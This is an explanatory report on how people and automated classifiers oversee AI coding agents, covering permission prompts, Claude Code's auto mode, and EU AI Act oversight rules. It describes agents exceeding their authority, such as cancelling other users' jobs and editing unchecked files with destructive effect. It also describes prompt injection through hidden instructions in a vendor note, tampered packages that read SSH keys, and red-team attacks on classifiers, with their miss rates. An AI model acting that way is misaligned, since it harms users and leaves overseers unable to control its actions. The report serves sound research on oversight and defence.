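Even if planted threats didn't change anyone's behaviour, they would let a company estimate how often its reviewers catch those kinds of threats, which it can't learn from approval logs. About 100 planted threats, spread across its staff, would be enough to estimate the average catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The software would have to block planted commands from running even when reviewers approved them.

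## What permission prompts leave out, and whether better ones help

An alert and suspicious reviewer can still approve a threat if the prompt doesn't contain the facts that would reveal it. Rest breaks and planted test threats don't supply those facts, so researchers have tried showing reviewers more information, letting them set rules in advance, and asking for their approval at different times.

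### Facts missing from the prompt

A prompt for `python3 setup.py` names a script but doesn't show its contents, which is where anything harmful would be. In the Scale X game, most players approved the malicious `npm run analyze` even though the script's text was on their screen. A reviewer who sees only a script's name has less information than those players did.

A permission prompt can show the whole command without showing its effects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a project in the programming language Rust. If an attacker has tampered with one of the packages the project depends on, a build that looks ordinary in the prompt can read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and rewrite the command line's settings.

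Harm can also come from a combination of steps. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to remember the original restriction and know how the agent made the file.

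### How often this matters in reported cases

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Most (205) came from GitHub, where developers report software problems. Overall, 158 reports described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

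Zhong and colleagues concluded that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these, uninformative prompts in 31, and both in six. **Clearer prompts could have directly helped in at most 31 of the 290 cases**, because people who approve everything automatically don't see the prompts. They argue, plausibly, that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything, but a count of reports can't establish this.

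The reports also can't provide a catch rate. People rarely complain when a reviewer blocks a threat, so most of the reports describe failures.

### What practitioners say they check

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they decide with incomplete information. They interviewed 18 people, found mainly through professional contacts, and stopped when new interviews produced no new themes. They then based a survey on these themes and shared it through industry contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and other social networks. Of the 115 people whose answers they kept, 107 went on to the questions about permissions. The other eight said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

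Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and the 47.7% seems high given that Anthropic's testers blocked only 14% of dangerous commands.

Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 67.3% were less willing to approve something that didn't fit the task. These habits would help against a command that wipes a disk but would do little in the invoice case, where the user asked for a report to be sent to the auditor. Preferring read-only access is also risky where secrets are involved, because a theft begins with the agent reading a file.

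Many practitioners know they see only part of what happens. Of all 115 respondents, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed to be doing, although 73.0% believed they fully understood the agents' behaviour. One interviewee said they had approved an action expecting one result, but the agent had done something different.

### Prompts that describe the whole workflow

Hossain and colleagues tested whether supplying the missing facts helps. Each of their 80 volunteers judged six harmful and six safe requests, using one of four prompt designs. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact tool, file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, in order.

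The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the pending action. It quoted the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it showed what the action would do given the earlier steps. The attachment was built from raw invoice rows, so sending it would transfer them to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind this statement. The ledger didn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the restriction.

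| Prompt | Harmful requests blocked | Safe requests blocked | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| With instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from each group's pooled decisions as if 20 people were one reviewer. These values suggest that the fuller prompts made reviewers better at telling harmful requests from safe ones and also more inclined to block requests.

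Most of the improvement came from adding information. The evidence that the ledger is better than the plain log is weak. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the share of harmful requests that reviewers approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the ledger.

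When threats are rare, fuller prompts add a lot of review time and blocked safe actions for each extra threat caught. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the study's rates hold. With the ledger, reviewers would catch about three more threats than with the short description. They would also spend about 17 seconds longer on each request, about 47 hours in total, and block almost 600 more safe actions. People would probably block fewer safe actions if they rarely met a harmful one, but the extra reading time would remain. A company could reduce that time by using the fuller prompt only for actions that send data out or can't be undone.

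The ledger didn't help reviewers catch hidden violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The volunteers also saw only correct consequence statements, an advantage that real users might not have. In practice, software has to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested their software for this separately, without people. It tracks which files an agent made from which others and checks this against the user's restrictions. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 safe actions. When the software blocked actions itself, one small language model caused unauthorised effects in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each model completed four fewer of its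 120 legitimate runs.

Those results depend on the software having a complete record of what the agent does. When records were incomplete, blocking every unclear case reduced the share of legitimate runs completed to 76.7%. Nobody has tested how reviewers respond when the consequence statement is wrong. They might trust a wrong statement more than a prompt that left them to work out the consequence themselves.

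### Explanations and false confidence

Reviewers can also be shown how the agent reached its result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. Participants looked for ordinary errors in finished work, so the studies measure how well explanations help people check an agent rather than how many threats people block.

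In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

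The second study compared three shorter summaries of completed tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written answer linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They took longest overall with the checklist, at almost nine minutes per task. The study tested each design on different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the tasks were.

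Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can make a mistake while carrying out a sensible plan, and a summary of the plan leaves out the details that would reveal the mistake.

In the third study, the researchers tested a design that combined the checklist with easier access to the agent's steps. They report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster with the new design (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With only 12 participants, the accuracy result is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a moderate improvement. The rise in confidence suggests that how well informed people feel is an unreliable measure of a permission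 prompt.

People can also work hard at checking and still miss important evidence. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested and examined an agent's work, but their checks didn't turn up the evidence they needed to find a defect that caused no visible failure. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found many more defects on some tasks than on others. Similarly, in HAT-Lab, even an alert that interrupted people helped much less in tasks that were hard to check.

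### Letting users write the rules in advance

Another approach is to ask people fewer questions. If users state in advance what an agent may spend, send, delete or read, they can decide calmly, and software can apply their decisions every time. Yan tested this idea in August 2026 on the 113 people who supervised the simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach.

After answering questions about their preferences, participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

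| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the first difference remained statistically reliable. No group showed a clear loss of useful work. Participants completed 94.1% of required actions when approving each one and 96.9% with automated review, and completion with standing rules was also high.

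Yan added 19 people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, which could have made the groups less comparable. But the gap was larger without them. Among the first 94 participants, those with standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved each action.

#### Most rules postponed the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. An "ask" rule decides nothing in advance. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (7 for each of 35 people), the rules sent 199 to a prompt, blocked 31 and allowed 15. Users then approved 133 of the 199. So 148 overreach actions ran, and **a person had just approved 133 of them.**

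Prompts per participant fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants' own choices removed only about two of the seven prompts saved. The other five were for actions outside the categories, which would have run automatically whatever rules people wrote.

The time saving was also too small to be reliable. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, so writing the rules probably took about half a minute. If they kept the same rules for a second day, they would save roughly 45 seconds compared with approving everything, but they would let more overreach through.

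People with standing rules approved much more when asked, which is harder to explain. They had the highest approval rate of the three groups for all seven overreach actions. For example, 48% of them approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, compared with 21% of those asked to approve each action.

Selection could explain part of the difference. People who wrote "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. But selection can't explain all of it, because even if everyone had refused the actions their rules blocked or allowed automatically, users would still have approved 133 of 245 (54%), compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

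Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, or a prompt triggered by their own rule may have seemed like a sign that the system was working. Yan's experiment wasn't designed to test either explanation. These participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, so their approvals didn't always match their stated preferences. They also reported about as much control as the other groups, so feeling in control didn't indicate how well they were protected.

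People had a good reason to choose "ask", since a single rule had to cover very different actions. A rule against spending would have stopped unwanted travel insurance, but also the airport ride the user had requested. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have done no harm there, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known that no required action would need private data.

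Yan suggests showing people which actions a rule would send back to them before they choose it, and offering narrower rules based on their decisions, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. These changes might lead people to choose more rules that decide some actions without sending them back, but the experiment didn't test them.

#### What the model and the software did

In the automated-review group, too, only users blocked overreach actions; the model (Claude Sonnet 5) never did. It had reviewed each action once before the study, and everyone in the group got the same decisions. It let 8 of the 11 required actions run and sent the other 3, along with all 7 overreach actions, to the user. If the software had blocked those 10 actions instead, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 required actions.

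This group's result also complicates the explanation that people miss threats because they are rare. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts these participants saw, compared with 39% for those who approved everything, yet they blocked slightly less of it. This is most likely because many of them read the prompts, understood them and liked what the agent proposed. If so, making overreach more common or more visible won't change many decisions.

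Standing rules also need software that recognises which actions they cover. Yan built such a system and tested it without participants. In simulations of "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it referred its least certain judgements to the user, it failed to stop 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The experiment with people used categories that the researcher had set by hand, so the rules would probably protect people somewhat less in practice.

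### Asking at a better moment

Most agents that do long tasks either ask about each risky action or present the finished result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate points where a check saves the most time. They had watched eight people supervise agents, who repeatedly followed the same routine. The people checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the rest.

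Their model calculates the expected cost of that routine. If the user last checked step i and will next check step j, the expected time to finish the task is, in simplified notation,

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{check}} + P\,T^*(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\,\bigl[\,D_m + R_m + T^*(m-1)\,\bigr]$$

P is the probability that the agent gets every step up to j right, and q_m is the probability that its first mistake is at step m. D_m is the time the user needs to find and correct that mistake, and R_m is the time the agent needs to redo the work. T* is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. The program works backwards from the end of the task, picking the next check that gives the smallest total expected time.

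Frequent checks take time, but so does correcting a mistake that the agent has built on. Zhou and colleagues put an agent's chance of getting each step right at 87.5% in an eight-step shopping task. The chance of an error-free run is then 0.875⁸, or about 34%, so a user who waits until the end to check will usually have to go back and correct something.

Forty-eight people from a university community tried the schedule while supervising simulated agents that did shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. People took an average of 229 seconds per task with checks along the way, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The checks along the way cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred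 having these checks.

Zhou and colleagues measured time, so their results don't show how many threats people would catch. Their model also relies on the assumption that users recognise a mistake when they check for one, which permission studies give little reason to expect. They also assume that redoing the work can repair every mistake, but it can't restore a deleted file that had no backup.

Applying the model directly to threats could even be harmful. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right rarely needs correcting, so the fastest schedule would include few checks, however much damage the remaining 0.1% could do. Zhou and colleagues recognise this, and suggest making the model account for harm and requiring a check before any high-stakes action, whatever the agent's record. Their finding about early errors does support asking people about an agent's plan. Claude Code users reject plans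 far more often than individual commands.

A system can ask the user about changes to files after the command has run but before the changes become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that does this. The agent works on what looks like the user's files, while the originals stay untouched. At the end, the user sees which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and keeps or discards the changes. This avoids the problem with `python3 setup.py`, because the user can judge what the script did without reading it.

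AI agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the job, and YoloFS held them for the user to review. The test didn't measure how often a person would spot the damage in those changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as usual, and interrupted the user less.

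Delaying the question doesn't protect secrets, because once an agent has read a password, discarding its changes can't make the password secret again. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the 290 reports, 17% involved leaks. YoloFS therefore blocks access to the user's home directory by default until the user decides whether to allow it. In the `cargo build` example, the user would see a request to read the SSH key itself, which there is no obvious reason to read when compiling a program.

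## Handing routine checks to an automated reviewer

For people to see fewer prompts, something else has to decide whether to allow the other actions. An *automated reviewer* is a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The most thoroughly tested one is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for Team plan customers. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

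### How auto mode decides

An action goes through up to four steps before it runs. Anthropic described the basic design in March 2026, and its *Configure auto mode* explains how users' own rules fit in.

1. Rules written by the user or their company apply first. A "deny" rule blocks the action and an "ask" rule sends it to a person, whatever the automated reviewer would have decided.
2. Some actions then run unchecked. These include reading files, editing most files inside the project folder, and running commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
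3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a *classifier*, a separate model that decides whether to block it. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to err towards blocking.
4. If that judgement is to block, the classifier looks at the same action again and reasons about it step by step. The second judgement is final.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't, or the output of commands, which could contain an attacker's text. A separate check scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Without the explanations and output, the classifier often lacks context. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier may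 be unable to tell whose job that is.

By default, the reviewer blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outsiders, and force-pushes, which overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists many more blocked actions. Users can lift most of these blocks by asking for the exact action, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, no request is enough, so users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

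After a block, the agent is instructed to find a safer approach, and the session continues. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. If the person approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. If nobody is there to answer the prompt, Claude Code ends the session.

Few sessions should reach these limits by chance. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of safe actions. At that rate, an agent would take about 5,000 safe actions on average to get twenty false blocks. A session that reaches a limit probably has a real problem or relies on a company server that nobody has configured the classifier to trust.

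### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August, Anthropic reported how auto mode handled the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89.0%) and the testers blocked 143 (13.6%). Auto mode alone blocked 800, a tester alone blocked 6, both blocked 137, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode approved | Total |
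|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 89% is hard to judge without seeing the commands, because commands that closely matched the classifier's rules would have been easy to catch. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands there were. If there were only twenty, the 116 misses could be two or three commands repeated many times. Anthropic doesn't give a false block rate for this test either.

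Suppose a dangerous command runs only if both the classifier and a person approve it. The combined catch rate is then

$$H_{\text{both}} = H_{\text{model}} + (1 - H_{\text{model}})\,h$$

where h is the person's catch rate on threats that the model missed. The testers caught 6 of those 116 commands, so h was 5.2%, and adding their votes raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. **A second check by someone who approves almost everything adds almost nothing**, and it brings back a prompt for every action.

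The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, almost three times their rate on the 116 it missed. Perhaps the commands that auto mode missed also looked less alarming to people. If the testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the combined catch rate would still have been only 90.5%.

People might catch even fewer dangerous actions when they know that software is also checking, because of the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in their flight simulation.

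An alert expert could add much more. If the expert caught 60% of the threats that the classifier missed, the combined catch rate would be 95.6%. The experiment provides little evidence about whether 60% is realistic, because its testers had a coding task to finish and nothing distinguished the dangerous prompt from the others. An expert who saw only a few hard cases, each with a warning, would work under nearly opposite conditions.

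### Misses and false blocks in Anthropic's own tests

Choosing those hard cases is difficult, as Anthropic's test results from March help show. The results include error rates after the fast judgement alone and after both judgements.

| Test set | Actions | Measure | Fast judgement only | Both judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
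| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Threats missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Threats missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second judgement removes most of the false blocks but also lets through some threats that the fast first judgement had flagged. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push.

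The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about 9. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The figure may also be too low, because Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune the classifier and to choose what information it receives. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

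A catch rate of 83% and a false block rate of 0.4% give a d′ of about 3.6, twice the roughly 1.8 for participants in Yan's study who decided on every action. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different actions. At these rates, among 10,000 actions with 10 threats, the classifier would stop about 8 threats and 40 safe actions.

A company could send an expert the actions that the fast judgement flagged and the second released. In the same 10,000 actions, that group would contain about 810 safe actions and one threat. The expert would see threats at almost the same rate as someone reviewing everything, because the classifier has already removed the threats it recognised. To send experts mostly real threats, the company would need a better signal of doubt. People can also approve a threat that the software correctly sends them, as participants in Yan's automated condition did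 with almost half of the overreach.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. By August, it was claiming that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The statements are compatible because the later tests compared auto mode with how people usually behave, not with careful review by people who knew what was at stake.

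#### Sessions that Anthropic had already flagged

Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

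These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and serious harm occurred in 63 of each. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. The monitoring might flag more auto-mode sessions because the agent does more in them. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of either kind it flagged or graded.

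Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose auto mode may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. A person may not have seen every "manually approved" command, because many users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, so some of the difference may come from commands that no person reviewed. The difference would still be a reason to prefer auto mode to manual approval as people actually use it, but it wouldn't show that the classifier judges commands better than people do.

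#### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

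Apollo had kept some attacks secret, so Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. That is good evidence of a general improvement. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, and Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't a miss rate for ordinary use. The post also doesn't say whether the stronger classifier blocked more safe actions.

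### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Classifiers are most likely to make mistakes when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 vague requests to delete old branches of code, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or clear out stored files. The environment also held similar items that belonged to other people or fell outside the request. The agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 were unsafe because they affected something it had no permission to touch.

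| | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits it didn't check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

On these tasks, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it checked and 31.9% of the safe ones, so it could not distinguish unauthorised actions from authorised ones (d′ was about zero). On Anthropic's data in March, d′ was about 3.6. Anthropic's March post lists an agent guessing which job to cancel as a case that auto mode is designed to block, but the classifier missed 17 of the 32 unsafe job cancellations.

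Unchecked file edits made the overall result worse. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review and undo the changes through version control. But in this test, the folder also held files that recorded which jobs, services and stored data existed, so editing one could have the same effect as deleting the job, service or data itself. The agent edited these files when it couldn't find the usual command; it wasn't trying to avoid the classifier.

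Auto mode still helped a little. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks. Most of the benefit came from requests to restart services.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous. More than half of the actions were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work, and 78 of the 115 misses came from the file-clearing tasks. In the other three kinds of task, the miss rate was 64%. The false block rate is also inflated, because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command and each retry counted again. Another Claude model judged which actions were safe. A person checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would barely change the result.

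Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks. A user would often know which jobs were theirs, information the classifier didn't have. But a user who approved by habit might have caught even fewer of the unsafe actions.

### What has changed since April

Anthropic has since added rules that address several of these situations. Auto mode now blocks changes to a shared cluster that affect more than what the user named. It also blocks the deletion of certain resources that the agent didn't create in the session, unless the user named them. The classifier now receives the current state of the code before a command that could discard unsaved work. Some other rules have become looser. In April, auto mode blocked agents from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, but it now usually allows this.

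The gap for file edits remains at least partly open. Anthropic's September documentation still lists file operations in the working folder as allowed by default, except in some protected locations. No known study has repeated the April test with the newer rules.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of auto mode in October, but on different tasks and with other companies' models as both agent and classifier. Of 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without an approval step. In another 102 tasks, the harm was hidden in a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, and the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The runs without approval also used different agent software, so the approval step may not account for the whole difference.

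A classifier given only a command's text can't observe the command's effects, and neither can a person reading a permission prompt. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore built a system, Caper, that runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection and shows the approving model what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the previous state.

Caper reduced harm to 6.7% in the first set of tasks and 7.8% in the second. It blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks designed to look identical to the dangerous ones from the outside. The same approving model blocked 61.8% of these harmless tasks when it lacked the information about effects, so the improvement came from better evidence rather than a greater tendency to block. Caper's creators ran this comparison on tasks they had partly built, so the results need independent confirmation.

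Clearer rules can also make an automated reviewer more accurate. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models on 2,643 synthetic agent actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the written rules raised the share of violations caught by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models available for the comparison, and reduced false alarms on 21 of them. With one model, the share caught rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while needless interruptions fell from 30.6% of safe actions to 4.8%. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells approval software.

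### Limiting what an agent can reach

Willison points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he doubts that any version could stop every attack that uses a malicious software package. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Even a low miss rate adds up over many threats. If a company's agents attempt ten dangerous commands and the reviewer catches each with a probability of 89%, the chance that at least one gets through is

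$$1 - 0.89^{10} \approx 69\%$$

This assumes the misses are independent. A limit on access doesn't depend on the reviewer catching anything. An agent without the password for the production database can't use it to delete the database, even if the classifier and a tired developer both approve the command.

Willison worries most about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic's strongest evidence on these attacks comes from a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without auto mode, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to improve. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the attacks had been optimised against an older model.

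The same test gives clearer evidence for automated review in a competitor's product. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access, and 5.83% of the time with the automated reviewer in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. If the reviewer caused this drop, it stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version shortly before the results appeared.

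Limits on access have drawbacks too. Anthropic describes a sandbox, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any need for the network breaks the isolation. Some jobs, such as updating a production server, also require dangerous access, so a person or an automated reviewer still has to judge the agent's actions.

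A company can limit access where the work allows it and use an automated reviewer for the rest. Limits can also leave reviewers with less to check. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

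## What human-in-the-loop rules can rely on

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that people can oversee AI systems well if they have the right tools and training. The clearest example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules.

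### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
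- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 doesn't otherwise require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum catch rate.

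According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the Act covers high-risk systems in two annexes. Annex I concerns product safety, and Annex III lists eight areas of use, including education, employment and law enforcement. An agent that a company creates to sift CVs is high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Adding a reviewer doesn't change this, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification".

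An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside both groups, even if it could delete a company's database. Most of the experiments on permission prompts therefore concern agents that Article 14 doesn't cover. The HAT-Lab task in which a corrupted agent ranked job candidates is closer to a regulated use.

The high-risk duties haven't started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

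### Whether anyone has to measure oversight

A company could satisfy much of Article 14 on paper without knowing whether its overseers catch anything. Langer and colleagues imagine an auditor's checklist with items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust". Alternatively, the company could run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a while, and count the faults they detect. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Experiments take expertise and money, and their results may not apply to another job.

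Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible.

The AI Act's duty on automation bias shows the problem, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve a dangerous command. In Mackworth's clock experiments, urging people to be especially attentive did not stop their detection from declining. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty would be hard to enforce, and that by focusing on providers it does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

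Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, goes further in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which suggests a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice. For example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to flag it and enter the right one. The guide sets no pass mark, and it limits the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one.

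The same guide usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It acknowledges that the number of actions often makes this impossible. Even where it is possible, validating every action is the approach most likely to cause approval fatigue.

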